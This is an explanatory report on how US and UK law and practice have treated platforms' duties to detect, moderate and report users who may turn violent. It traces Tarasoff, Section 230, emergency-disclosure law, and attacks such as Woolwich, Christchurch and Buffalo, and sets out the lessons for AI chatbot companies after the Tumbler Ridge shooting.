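# Platform liability and moderation duties for dangerous users: the social media precedent and AI chatbots

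## What the law asked of online services before the attacks: 1976 to 2008

Platform liability law determines when an online service is legally responsible for harm its users cause. It overlaps with moderation, which means finding and acting on content or accounts that break a service's rules. The overlap is hardest to manage when a user may be planning violence. After attacks in the 2010s and early 2020s, critics blamed social media companies for failing to spot or report the attacker. When companies watched more closely and reported more people, critics blamed them for surveillance and false alarms. Makers of AI chatbots now face the same two criticisms. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, by the law professor Anat Lior (2026), recounts that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT,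 had earlier flagged her conversations and suspended her account but reportedly did not tell the police. If OpenAI had reported every user whose messages looked like hers, police would probably have gone to the homes of many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

A company handles a dangerous user in up to four steps. First, it detects a possible problem, usually because software or another user raises a flag, a signal that a message or account may break the rules. Someone then reviews the flag. Next, the company may restrict the account by deleting a post or by suspending or banning the user. Finally, it may refer the user to the police, which means reporting them without being asked. A company can stop after any of these steps, and in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI stopped after restricting the account.

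A company can miss a dangerous user or report a harmless one, which is a false positive. The referral threshold is the level of apparent danger at which a company calls the police. With the same information, a lower threshold leads the company to report more dangerous users but also more harmless ones. Better information can reduce both errors, but a company usually gets it by reading more of what its users write, which is the surveillance that the other set of critics objects to.

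### The no-duty rule and the therapist's exception

Under the common law, which courts develop case by case, nobody has a general duty to control another person's conduct or to warn the people that person endangers. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California restated this rule and then made an exception that most later arguments about a duty to warn or protect rely on.

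The court was deciding only whether the victim's parents could bring a case, so it took their allegations as true. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he would kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital for observation. Moore told the campus police, then wrote to their chief. Officers took Poddar into custody, found him rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter and ordered that the copies and Moore's notes be destroyed and that nobody take steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar persuaded her brother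 to share an apartment with him near her home, and on October 27 he killed her.

Under the exception, a person may owe a duty to act if they have a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the foreseeable victim. The therapists had no relationship with Tarasoff, but Poddar was their patient, and the court held that this was enough. It drew on older cases in which doctors who failed to diagnose a contagious disease were liable to the people their patients infected. It also cited a federal case about a mental patient whom the Veterans Administration had placed on a farm without telling the farmer his history. The patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her, and the agency was liable.

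The court therefore held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when the therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another. Depending on the facts, reasonable care might mean warning the victim, notifying the police or doing something else.

Moore had already called the police in *Tarasoff*, although people now cite the case as authority for doing so. He had gone through detection, review and referral, and the claim that survived was that he and his colleagues knew Poddar was at large again and told neither Tarasoff nor anyone likely to reach her. A state immunity statute barred the claim that they should have had him confined. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result, doubted that the law should require more than notifying the police. The officers who had held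 and released Poddar won outright because the court found no special relationship between them and either Poddar or Tarasoff. That part of the ruling bears on any company whose only link to a user is an account, because if brief custody does not create a special relationship, it is far from clear that a subscription does.

The parties disagreed most over what a therapist has to know. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists cannot reliably predict violence, consistently overpredict it, and are wrong more often than right. The court accepted that prediction was difficult but imposed the duty anyway. It required only the ordinary skill of the profession, and added that "proof, aided by hindsight, that he or she judged wrongly" would not establish negligence. The court also reasoned that an unnecessary warning does the patient uncertain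 harm, and much less than confinement would, while a failure to warn may lead to a death. It therefore called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay."

The ruling called for less reporting than that phrase can suggest. The court observed that patients often voice threats in therapy but carry out few of them, and it wrote that therapists should not routinely reveal them. Therapists should disclose a threat only when necessary to avert danger to others, and then discreetly, preserving as much of the patient's privacy as safety allowed.

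Mosk joined the result because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing, but he rejected liability for failing to predict one. He argued that psychiatric forecasts were too unreliable for there to be a professional standard. His distinction between what a defendant knew and what it should have known matters a great deal when the defendant is a company with software. If the duty begins only with actual knowledge, the company has a reason not to monitor its users, whereas a duty that covers what it should have known pushes it to monitor everything. Most US states now recognise some version of the *Tarasoff* duty, according to Lior, who warns that a similar duty on AI companies might lead them to monitor less to avoid the knowledge that triggers it. The first court decisions about online services had already given companies a reason not to monitor, in a dispute unrelated to violence.

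### Two rulings that made moderation risky

Defamation law had long treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, whoever wrote it, while a bookshop or newsstand is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel in what it sold. In the early 1990s, judges had to decide whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

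A federal trial court in the Southern District of New York gave the first answer in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (1991). CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 discussion forums. One forum carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism, which described a rival publication as a "new start-up scam." The rival sued. CompuServe did not dispute, for the purposes of its motion, that the statements were defamatory. It argued that it was a distributor and had no way of knowing about them, because the newsletter's publisher uploaded each issue straight to subscribers without CompuServe seeing it first. The court agreed and ended the case against CompuServe. In a passage reproduced by the Digital Media Law Project, the court compared the company's editorial control with that of a public library, bookshop or newsstand, and said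 that examining everything it carried was no more feasible for CompuServe than for any other distributor.

Prodigy ran its service differently, which exposed it to greater liability. The company had at least two million subscribers, marketed itself as a family-oriented network, and compared itself in the press to a newspaper. Software scanned every bulletin-board post for offensive language, and contractors called Board Leaders enforced the company's guidelines. They could delete a post and send its writer a prepared explanation. Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, sued after an anonymous user of the "Money Talk" board accused it of criminal fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a judge of the Supreme Court of New York ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. Prodigy argued that users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. The judge replied that the company had made a "conscious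 choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control," and that greater liability came with it.

Together the rulings penalised the first three steps. A service that looked for bad content and removed some of it risked being liable for everything it left up, while a service that never looked kept the bookshop's protection. The judge in the Prodigy case recognised this objection but thought customers who wanted a supervised service would pay enough to cover the extra risk.

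Later retellings exaggerate the contrast between the two companies. CompuServe had hired an outside firm to review, edit and delete material in the forum that carried Rumorville, so that forum also had an editor, though a more distant one. Neither ruling bound courts elsewhere. EFF, the digital-rights group, made that point about *Cubby* at the time, and the Supreme Court of New York, which ruled against Prodigy, is the state's trial-level court despite its name. Stratton Oakmont settled and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the decision overturned, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. But services feared that other courts would follow the Prodigy ruling, and they raised that concern with Congress.

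### Section 230 and the problem of notice

Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, read about the two cases and thought the incentives they created were backwards. He and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote the provision that became Section 230 of the Communications Act, which took effect in February 1996. Its title in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, describes its purpose better than its later reputation does. Congress listed several policies in the provision, including removing "disincentives for the development and utilization of blocking and filtering technologies."

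The main protections are in two paragraphs. Paragraph (c)(1) provides that nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. This protects a service from liability for leaving such information up, which directly reverses the Prodigy ruling. Under paragraph (c)(2), a service is not liable for restricting access in good faith to material it considers obscene, "excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable," even where the Constitution protects the material. The same paragraph protects a service that gives others the technical means to block such material.

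Section 230 protects a service only for information from another "information content provider," a term that covers anyone responsible even in part for creating or developing the information. It therefore does not protect a service's own words, and whether a chatbot's replies count as the company's own words is a question for the lawsuits of 2026. Section 230 also does not change federal criminal law or communications privacy law. Its text deals with blocking and publishing and does not mention telling the police about a user.

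Section 230(c)(1) refers only to publishers and speakers, so a service that knew about a defamatory post because the victim had complained might still be liable as a distributor. *Cubby* did not settle the question, because the service in that case had not known about the material. Kenneth Zeran brought the distributor argument to the Fourth Circuit in *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* (1997). Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with jokes about the attack, and told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement, but he ran his business from that number and could not change it. He called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post. New ones appeared over the following days, and Zeran called repeatedly. By April 30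 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. After a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read the advertisement on air, he received many death threats and the local police kept watch on his house.

Zeran claimed that once AOL had notice, it had a duty to remove the posts promptly, send its subscribers a correction, and screen for further posts. The appeals court rejected all of these claims, holding that Section 230 bars any suit over a publisher's traditional functions, such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. It counted distributors as one kind of publisher for this purpose. *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, quotes a passage in which the court reasoned that no service could check millions of posts one by one, and that a service facing liability for each of them might allow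 less speech.

Another part of the reasoning is more relevant to dangerous users. The trial judge had concluded, and the appeals court agreed, that liability based on notice would defeat Congress's aim of encouraging services to monitor. A service that screens its boards finds more harmful posts than one that does not, and finding a post gives the service notice of it. If notice created liability, screening would therefore expose a service to more liability, as it had under the Prodigy ruling.

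Critics thought the court had gone too far. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* called the opinion "less carefully thought-out" than the trial judge's, and said it was ironic to read a broad free-speech purpose into a decency statute that Congress had drafted to promote screening. This criticism has force, because the worry about monitoring explains why a service should not be liable for what its own searches turn up much better than it explains why AOL should owe nothing to a man who had called repeatedly to report the posts. Other courts still followed *Zeran*, including the Supreme Court of California in 2006 and the federal appeals court in Boston in 2007, which held that the immunity applies even after notice.

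### What a service could tell the police

A different statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, governed referrals to the police. It forbids companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from knowingly revealing the contents of their customers' messages, with some exceptions. One early exception let a provider give the police material that appeared to concern a crime, but only if the provider had obtained it "inadvertently." Read literally, this again put companies that searched at a disadvantage, because the exception covered a threat found by accident but not the same threat found by searching.

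Congress added an exception for emergencies in October 2001 through section 212 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law it passed after the September 11 attacks. Willie Hulon, an FBI assistant director, explained why it was needed in *Emergency Disclosure Provision of the USA Patriot Act* (2005). He testified that before then, a customer could have sued a provider for volunteering information to the government, even if the disclosure saved lives. He did not mention the older exception for inadvertently obtained evidence of crime, though it would not have helped a provider whose information pointed to a danger but not a crime.

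The exception is now in 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), part of the section called *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010). A provider may disclose the contents of communications to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that someone is at risk of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency requires disclosure without delay. The 2001 version required a reasonable belief that the danger was immediate. Congress replaced reasonable belief with good faith and dropped the word "immediate" in 2002 for message contents, and in 2006 for customer records such as names and addresses. A company that honestly misjudges a user is therefore in a much safer position than it would have been under the 2001 test, when it had to prove its fears reasonable.

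The exception allows disclosure only to a governmental entity. A provider that learned of a plan like Poddar's could use it to pass his messages to the police but not to the woman he meant to kill. The Tarasoff family had complained that she was not warned.

The provision allowed providers to disclose dangers but did not require them to. At a hearing on the provision, which the House Judiciary Committee published as *Implementation of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005), Assistant Attorney General William Moschella testified that providers had no legal obligation to search customers' communications for dangers (a duty to monitor) or to disclose a known danger to the authorities (a duty to report). He called the provision "purely voluntary authority" and likened a provider to a party guest who overhears two people discussing a violent crime and is free to tell the police.

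Hulon acknowledged that the government more often approached the provider, so the party guest was not the typical case. In one of the cases that Moschella described, a mosque in Detroit had reported emailed death threats to the FBI, which then asked an internet provider who had sent them. In another, a 13-year-old girl had disappeared from her Pittsburgh home, and a provider's answer to an FBI request led agents to the house in Virginia where a man was holding her captive. These are emergency disclosures, in which a company hands over data without a court order because a life may be at risk. They show that the exception could work quickly and well, but they are poor evidence about referrals, where nobody has complained yet and the company has to judge for itself whether a user means what he writes.

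At that hearing, Bobby Scott, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, made the opposite complaint, that disclosures took place with almost no outside check and without notice to the person concerned before or afterwards. He wanted to know how often officials had used the power where there was no imminent threat, or where no prosecution followed. John Conyers, the full committee's senior Democrat, had been willing a day earlier to renew the provision on conditions, but now wanted it to lapse. He said nothing ensured that officials used it only when they truly had no time to get a warrant.

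Congress kept the provision and in 2006 added a reporting requirement that partly answered Scott. The Attorney General must now report each year how many accounts the Justice Department received message contents from under the emergency exception, and must summarise the basis for disclosure where an investigation closed without charges. These summaries are at best a rough guide to false positives, because police may drop a case for many reasons and a warning that prevents an attack may leave nothing to prosecute. The reports also leave out disclosures to state and local police.

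### The position in 2008

By the end of 2008, a US service was free to watch its users for signs of violence and to ignore or report what it saw. Section 230 protected it whether it left a threatening post up or took it down. The Stored Communications Act allowed but did not require it to go to the police in an emergency. The main exception was child sexual abuse material, which federal law required providers to report when they found it. No such law covered threats of violence, and the *Tarasoff* duty rested on a relationship between therapist and patient that had no settled counterpart between a company and its account holders.

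Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig (2005), in *Rebooting Cybertort Law*, thought this freedom far too wide. They called cyberspace "an ideal legal environment" for wrongdoers because US providers had no duty to limit harm from ongoing crimes and other wrongs on their services. They proposed a limited duty to remove or block such activity after actual notice, bringing US law closer to the European Union's Electronic Commerce Directive. Even their reform stopped at the third step, since it would have required a provider to act against the content but let it decide whether to call the police.

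## Attacks after which platforms were blamed for missing the signs: 2013 to 2022

US law left online services free to ignore or report what their users wrote, and a series of attacks from 2013 led people to blame companies for how they used that freedom. Usually, investigators or reporters found after an attack that the attacker had left a trail online. Politicians and relatives then blamed the platform that had hosted or spread his words, and the company promised to watch its users more closely. In several of the best-known cases, however, the company could not have seen the trail in time, or someone else already knew about the attacker, or both.

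### The murder of Lee Rigby

On May 22, 2013, Michael Adebolajo and Michael Adebowale drove a car into Lee Rigby, an off-duty British soldier, near his barracks in Woolwich, London, then killed him with knives. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the UK's intelligence agencies, spent 18 months on the case. Its *Report on the intelligence relating to the murder of Fusilier Lee Rigby* (2014) found that only one piece of evidence that emerged after the attack could have been decisive. In an online exchange in December 2012, Adebowale told an extremist overseas that he wanted to murder a soldier because of British military action in Iraq and Afghanistan. He had no definite plan yet, and the other man encouraged him. The agencies first learned of the exchange when a third party gave it to them on June 6, 2013, two weeks after the murder. The committee did not name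 the platform, but the BBC's *Lee Rigby murder* identified it as Facebook.

Adebowale had eleven accounts with the company. Its software had closed seven before the murder, four of them for apparent links to terrorism. Another of the seven, closed for a different reason, turned out to have ties to more than eight terrorism accounts. (The BBC's count of eight accounts closed for terrorist content is too high.) No employee reviewed any of the seven, and nobody told the authorities about them. The exchange about killing a soldier took place on another account, which the software did not close and which Adebowale closed himself shortly afterwards.

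Officials at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, found it odd that the company had closed so many accounts but missed the important one, and the committee was also surprised. As far as the committee could establish, the software did not examine the content of messages, so the company had not known about the exchange. Neither the company nor GCHQ fully explained the system to the committee.

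The software detected something and restricted the accounts, which are two of the four steps a company can take with a dangerous user, but the company skipped the other two, review and referral. OpenAI later faced much the same complaint after Tumbler Ridge, although its staff had looked at the account. It is unclear whether a review would have helped in Adebowale's case. GCHQ later obtained the content of six of his accounts, including four that the company had closed over links to terrorism. Apart from the December exchange, it found some interest in Islamist extremism but "nothing to point to intent." It had not received the content of his other five accounts, so it could not rule out that they held something worse.

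The committee's argument for a referral therefore had to be indirect. If MI5, the domestic security service, had heard that Adebowale appeared to be in contact with terrorist organisations, it might have made different decisions about him, and those decisions might have led it to the exchange.

The committee recommended two different referral thresholds. Under the first, companies would immediately review any account they closed over possible links to terrorism, and pass on evidence of a "specific intention to commit a terrorist act." Under the second, they would notify the authorities whenever an automatic trigger for terrorism went off, and the authorities would take the next step. From what GCHQ saw, Adebowale's closed accounts would have met the second threshold but probably not the first. However, every other account the software closed for the same reasons would also have met the second,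 and MI5 was already investigating several thousand people over links to Islamist extremism.

### What the agencies already knew

MI5 already knew about these men. They had appeared in seven of the agencies' investigations between them, and MI5 had investigated Adebolajo under five operations since 2008. He was a high priority in two, and MI5 used a broad range of intrusive techniques against him but found no evidence that he was planning an attack.

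The Intelligence and Security Committee also found a good deal of delay and error. After Kenya arrested Adebolajo in 2010, apparently on his way to join the militant group al-Shabaab, MI5 took four months to open an investigation into him. In January 2013 its investigators failed to request billing records for the landline at Adebowale's home, which would have shown a call to a number in Yemen that officials associated with extremism. Later that year, an application for more intrusive surveillance of Adebowale took nearly twice as long as it should have and reached the Home Office the day before the murder.

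Even so, the committee concluded that no single error had affected the outcome, and that the agencies could not have prevented the murder given what they knew at the time. MI5's director general had warned it against trying to make "reliable predictions about alternative realities." The committee was more willing to speculate about the company, and saw a "significant possibility" that MI5 would have prevented the attack if it had seen the December exchange.

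Treating the two differently is partly justified, because a written intention to murder a soldier is much stronger evidence than a phone record. But the company had not seen the exchange either. When the Intelligence and Security Committee (2014) announced its findings, its chairman, Sir Malcolm Rifkind, called the company the one party that could have made a difference and said it was providing a "safe haven for terrorists," however unintentionally. That criticism is fair for the accounts that the company closed for terrorism and did not look at. Applied to the exchange itself, the criticism amounts to a demand that the company search its users' private messages.

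The committee had asked seven large companies whether they did anything of the kind. Only Google described automated monitoring of its networks, mostly for spam, suspicious logins and dangerous websites, and it said it could not review even a small percentage of what users uploaded. Twitter said monitoring was unfeasible and would burden the free exchange of information. Yahoo said monitoring its mail and messenger services would breach users' privacy, though it would report an imminent risk of death if it became aware of one. Facebook said it prioritised the most serious reports from users. The committee replied that two terrorists writing to each other were unlikely to report themselves. It thought privacy should not prevail where someone might be planning an atrocity.

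Many people agreed with the committee's criticism. The prime minister, David Cameron, told MPs that the companies had a "social responsibility" to act. Rigby's sister told *The Sun* that Facebook had "blood on their hands," according to The Conversation's *Lee Rigby report is another weapon in the propaganda war*. His uncle, however, told the BBC he did not believe anyone could have stopped the murder. The Independent asked in the headline of its *Lee Rigby report* what use it was to spot terrorist activity and tell nobody.

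Facebook answered that it did not allow terrorist content and took steps to keep it off the site. Isabella Sankey of Liberty, a civil liberties group, accused the committee of blaming companies for not doing the agencies' work. A security researcher wrote on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that the agencies' spin doctors had found a convenient way to divert attention from the agencies' failings. Jim Killock, director of the Open Rights Group, argued in *ISC report into Lee Rigby’s murder is misleading* that internet companies "must not become an arm of the surveillance state" and that the agencies should concentrate on targeted surveillance of people like Adebolajo.

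Killock's argument is strong against requiring companies to read everyone's messages. It is weaker against asking them to have a person review an account they have already closed for terrorism, because this affects only a small group of users whom the companies themselves have singled out.

According to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament Report* (2015), the company agreed to "rapidly improve" how it identified imminent threats and reported them to law enforcement, and ministers were pressing other companies to do the same. MI5 set up a programme for managing people it had stopped actively investigating and developed a new method for assessing people who might attack alone or in small groups. The government said this method had already helped to stop one man at an advanced stage of planning. In the United States, senators proposed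 a bill in 2015 that would have made companies report terrorist activity.

Fortune (2016) reported that a committee of British MPs found it "alarming" that social media companies had teams of only a few hundred employees monitoring billions of accounts, and that the committee urged the companies to put staff inside a police operations centre. After the 2017 attacks in Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee complained that companies had made "little tangible progress" since its report on Rigby, according to the defence think tank RUSI.

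### A killing in Cleveland

Adebowale's message went unseen for months. On April 16, 2017, an attacker in Cleveland, Ohio, announced his intention on his own Facebook account but left almost no time to act on it. Osofsky's *Community Standards and Reporting* gives Facebook's timeline. The man uploaded a video saying that he intended to commit murder. Two minutes later, he uploaded another that showed him shooting 74-year-old Robert Godwin. Eleven minutes after that, he confessed in a five-minute live broadcast.

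Facebook initially said that nobody had reported the first video. On April 21, after a further review, it said that it had found reports, but that all of them had come in after Godwin's death. An earlier report probably would not have saved him, because the videos were uploaded only two minutes apart. In that time, a reviewer would have had to watch the first video, believe it, work out where the man who posted it was and reach the police, who would then have had to find him.

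Facebook responded to the killing much more slowly than it needed to. A user reported the live confession soon after it ended, but Facebook took almost two hours to disable the account. The company instead emphasized that it had disabled the account 23 minutes after the first report of the shooting video, but nobody reported that video until more than an hour and 45 minutes after it was posted.

In *It's Time the FCC Step in Before There's Another Facebook Murder Video*, Johnson and Cianciolo (2017) called for the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, to act. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told a developer conference that the company had "a lot more to do." Facebook promised to make reporting easier and reviews faster, and it was already using software to stop people from resharing the videos in full. These measures could shorten the time a video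 of a murder stayed online, but they could do little to prevent a murder.

### Facebook's software for suicide risk

By then Facebook was already testing a system that could lead to a call to the police before anyone had complained, though it looked for users who might harm themselves, not others. Facebook's *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (2017) announced a limited US test in March, more than a month before the Cleveland killing. According to The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018), Facebook expanded its efforts after several people broadcast their suicides on Facebook Live early in 2017.

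The engineers first tried looking for words and phrases that experts associated with suicide. This failed because people constantly use such words about other things, such as homework. Facebook (2018) described the machine-learning system that replaced the list:

1. One program scored the text of a post. It broke the text into chunks and gave each chunk a weight, which was higher if the chunk had appeared more often in posts that reviewers had judged suicidal than in other posts.
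2. Another program scored the comments in the same way. Friends who wrote "Tell me where you are" were a sign of greater danger than friends who wrote "Call anytime."
3. A further program combined these scores with other details, such as the time of day and the day of the week. Features drawn from text made up about 80 percent of the weight in the best version.
4. If the combined score was high enough, the post went to a human reviewer.

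The engineers later added neural networks, which could pick up patterns in whole sentences. In *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, Card (2018) explained that the team had few suicidal posts to learn from and an enormous number of ordinary ones. The team also got much better results by using, as negative examples, posts that worried users had reported but reviewers had found harmless, the kind the software was most likely to get wrong.

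Facebook followed the same steps whether software or a friend had raised the flag. A trained reviewer decided whether the person seemed to be at risk. If so, Facebook showed the person helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. When the danger looked imminent, a specialised team decided whether to make a referral, which is a request to local emergency services for a wellness check, usually a visit by police officers to the person's home.

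Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, reported that the software had prompted over 100 wellness checks in one month, not counting those prompted by user reports. By September 2018 the total was over 1,000, according to Card. Two months later Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had helped emergency services reach around 3,500 people worldwide in the previous year. He did not say how many of those cases had started with the software, so his figure is not directly comparable to the other two.

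None of these numbers measures how often Facebook was right. The company told the Times that it did not follow up after it called the police, citing privacy. A spokeswoman, Emily Cain, gave Marks a slightly different explanation, reported in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019). She said emergency services usually kept the outcome confidential and only occasionally shared it with the company.

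Results were mixed in the four cases for which the Times obtained police reports. In Rock Hill, South Carolina, a Facebook employee gave the police the coordinates of a man's phone, and officers found him and took him to hospital. Two other people had called about him but did not know where he was. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, Facebook called almost an hour after another police department had raised the alarm, and by then the man had died. In Macon, Georgia, officers had already reached a teenager when Facebook called. In Ohio, a woman told the officer Facebook had sent that she was not suicidal, but he did not believe her and said she must go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody. The police report does not show whether she was a false positive, and Facebook would not normally have learned how the visit ended.

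Marks, a health law scholar, made the most detailed case against the system. Facebook had no medical records and had trained its software on the judgments of users and moderators, so he argued the software might only be predicting what those people perceived as suicide risk. He also thought a false positive could do serious harm, because police might force a healthy person into hospital, and a visit from armed officers could turn violent. His example was John Albers, a high-school student whom police shot dead in January 2018 after a caller told them he had threatened suicide in a video chat. Facebook had nothing to do with that call, so the case is evidence of the danger of wellness checks in general, not of errors by the software.

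The figures that Marks cites also show why even a careful reviewer will often be wrong. About 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2015, roughly seven times the 1.4 million or so who attempted it. The difficulty is the base rate, or how common something is in the population before any test. Even if a company could identify everyone with serious suicidal thoughts, most of them would not make an attempt. Homicide is rarer, with about 17,000 American deaths in 2016 compared with nearly 45,000 from suicide. A company looking for future killers would therefore have to find a smaller group among everyone who writes about violence.

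Other critics focused on consent. Users could opt out only by not posting or by leaving Facebook. The company did not run the software in the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of health information. CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* reported on a 2019 paper by Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist. They praised the aim but wanted Facebook to meet the standards of clinical research, including informed consent and review by outside experts. Torous had told the Times that the system was "black box medicine," because outsiders could not tell what it detected or whether the response suited the risk.

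Facebook denied that it was doing health screening or collecting health data. It said it had chosen to err on the side of getting help to people quickly. John Draper, the director of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, considered the company well ahead of others, though the nonprofit that ran the Lifeline had received money from Facebook.

The critics objected that Facebook was sending police to people's homes under a threshold it did not publish and without finding out what happened when they arrived. Better evidence would have helped Facebook too, but it was slow to appear. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a 2022 review of research, concluded that it would take large, well-designed studies to show whether software like Facebook's reduced suicide rates. The company, now called Meta, still alerts emergency services when it sees an imminent risk, according to Meta's *Suicide prevention*.

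### Christchurch and hash matching

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast part of the attack in a 17-minute stream on Facebook Live. Facebook, as quoted by Just Security, said that fewer than 200 people watched it live and that none of them reported it. The first user report came 29 minutes after the stream began, 12 minutes after it had ended. Business Insider noted that Jared Holt, a reporter, disputed the claim that nobody had reported the video while it was live. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Viewers of New Zealand shooting livestream didn’t flag video, Facebook says*, a Facebook lawyer said that the company had removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police.

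A report during the stream could have ended it sooner, but the attack was already under way. The spread of the recording was a bigger problem for Facebook. About 4,000 people viewed the original before the company removed it. Before Facebook knew about the video, someone had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, a message board popular with the far right. In the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more that had got through. It therefore stopped roughly four in five before anyone could see them on the site.

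It did this by hash matching. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, which the BBC's *Facebook* compared to a digital fingerprint. Once a moderator has identified a video as forbidden, the company stores its hash, calculates the hash of each new upload and blocks those that match. The simplest kind of hash changes completely if someone alters the file at all, so companies also use hashes that stay similar when videos look similar. They then have to decide how close a match must be, because too strict a threshold lets cropped or re-filmed copies through and too lenient a threshold blocks videos that merely resemble the original.

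Hash matching can limit the spread of an attacker's video once somebody has identified a copy, but it cannot discover a new attack. It intrudes less than most monitoring because it does not have to interpret what a user means. But it cannot distinguish a supporter who shares the video from a journalist who uses the footage in a report, so a person or a rule still has to make that decision.

New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, told her parliament that platforms were "the publisher, not just the postman." Courts in the United States had argued over almost the same distinction in the 1990s, before Section 230 made it largely irrelevant there. On May 15, 2019, Ardern and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Amazon, to eliminate terrorist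 and violent extremist content online. The companies agreed to work on preventing uploads of such content, to reduce the risks of live video and to cooperate during a crisis. The United States, which had earlier cited concerns about free speech, joined in 2021.

Facebook also began suspending users from live broadcasting if they broke certain rules. The industry's Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which already ran a shared database of hashes, adopted a procedure for circulating new hashes quickly after an attack. The database allows a company that finds a video to help others block it without sending them the video.

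These were real improvements, but they dealt mainly with content. Companies' commitments in the Call focused on removing material and limiting its spread, and set no threshold for referring a dangerous user to the police. New Zealand's royal commission on the attack concluded in 2020 that the country's agencies could have detected the gunman's plans only by chance.

### Buffalo

On May 14, 2022, an 18-year-old white gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He broadcast the attack on Twitch, Amazon's live-video service, which removed the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began. The Christchurch stream on Facebook had run for 17 minutes. But someone still recorded the Buffalo video, and copies spread to other sites, where one drew millions of views.

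The attacker had also kept a log for months on Discord, a chat service whose users meet in groups called servers. In it he wrote about his racist beliefs and his preparations, including his visits to the supermarket. The server was private, and Discord said that, according to its records, nobody else had seen the log until about 30 minutes before the attack, when he invited a small group and some of them joined.

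Discord's position resembled that of the company in the Rigby case. It held the log, but no other user could have reported it until the last half hour, and to find it earlier Discord would have had to search the private writing of people nobody had complained about. No friends were reading along, so the log also lacked the kind of comments that had made Facebook's suicide-detection software more accurate. A reviewer who saw the log would have found it much easier to judge than Adebowale's closed accounts, because it described a target and a plan.

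New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, asked the state's attorney general, Letitia James, to investigate the platforms. James published her findings in October 2022. She concluded that the gunman had absorbed his ideology on 4chan, a largely anonymous message board, where he had also come across footage of the Christchurch attack. Hash matching had kept that video off the large platforms fairly well, but it had no effect on sites willing to leave it up. James acknowledged that Twitch had acted quickly but thought even two minutes was too long, because attackers broadcast to win an audience and inspire others.

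She called for restrictions on live video, such as delays or checks on who could broadcast, and penalties for people who made or spread videos of killings. She also wanted Congress to change Section 230 so that a platform could claim protection only if it showed that it had taken reasonable steps against unlawful violent content. Families of the victims sued several of the companies.

The police had also dealt with this attacker before. In June 2021, when he was 17, he wrote in a school assignment that he planned to commit a murder-suicide. The school told the state police, who took him to a hospital for an evaluation. He claimed that he had been joking, and the hospital released him. He later wrote in the Discord log that he had not been joking, and that he could still buy guns because he had claimed to be. Four days after the shooting, Hochul ordered the state police to seek a court order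 to keep guns from anyone they had probable cause to think was a threat to himself or others.

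## Laws that make platforms report users, and what over-reporting did: 2008 to 2025

No US law required Facebook, Twitch or Discord to tell the police about a user who seemed to be planning an attack. Federal law does require companies to report the sexual exploitation of children when they find it, and they sent more than 21 million reports in 2025. That system is the best evidence of what happens when a government makes companies report their users. Police have rescued children and arrested abusers because of it, but they receive far more reports than they can sort. Lawmakers in the United States, Germany, Canada and the European Union have since tried to create similar duties for terrorism and violence.

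### A duty to report without a duty to search

The current US law, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, *Reporting requirements of providers*, dates from 2008. It requires a company to report "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of an apparent offence. The report goes to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a largely government-funded nonprofit, has run since 1998. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and passes the report to the police. At first the duty mainly covered images and videos of abuse. In 2024 the REPORT Act added the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking.

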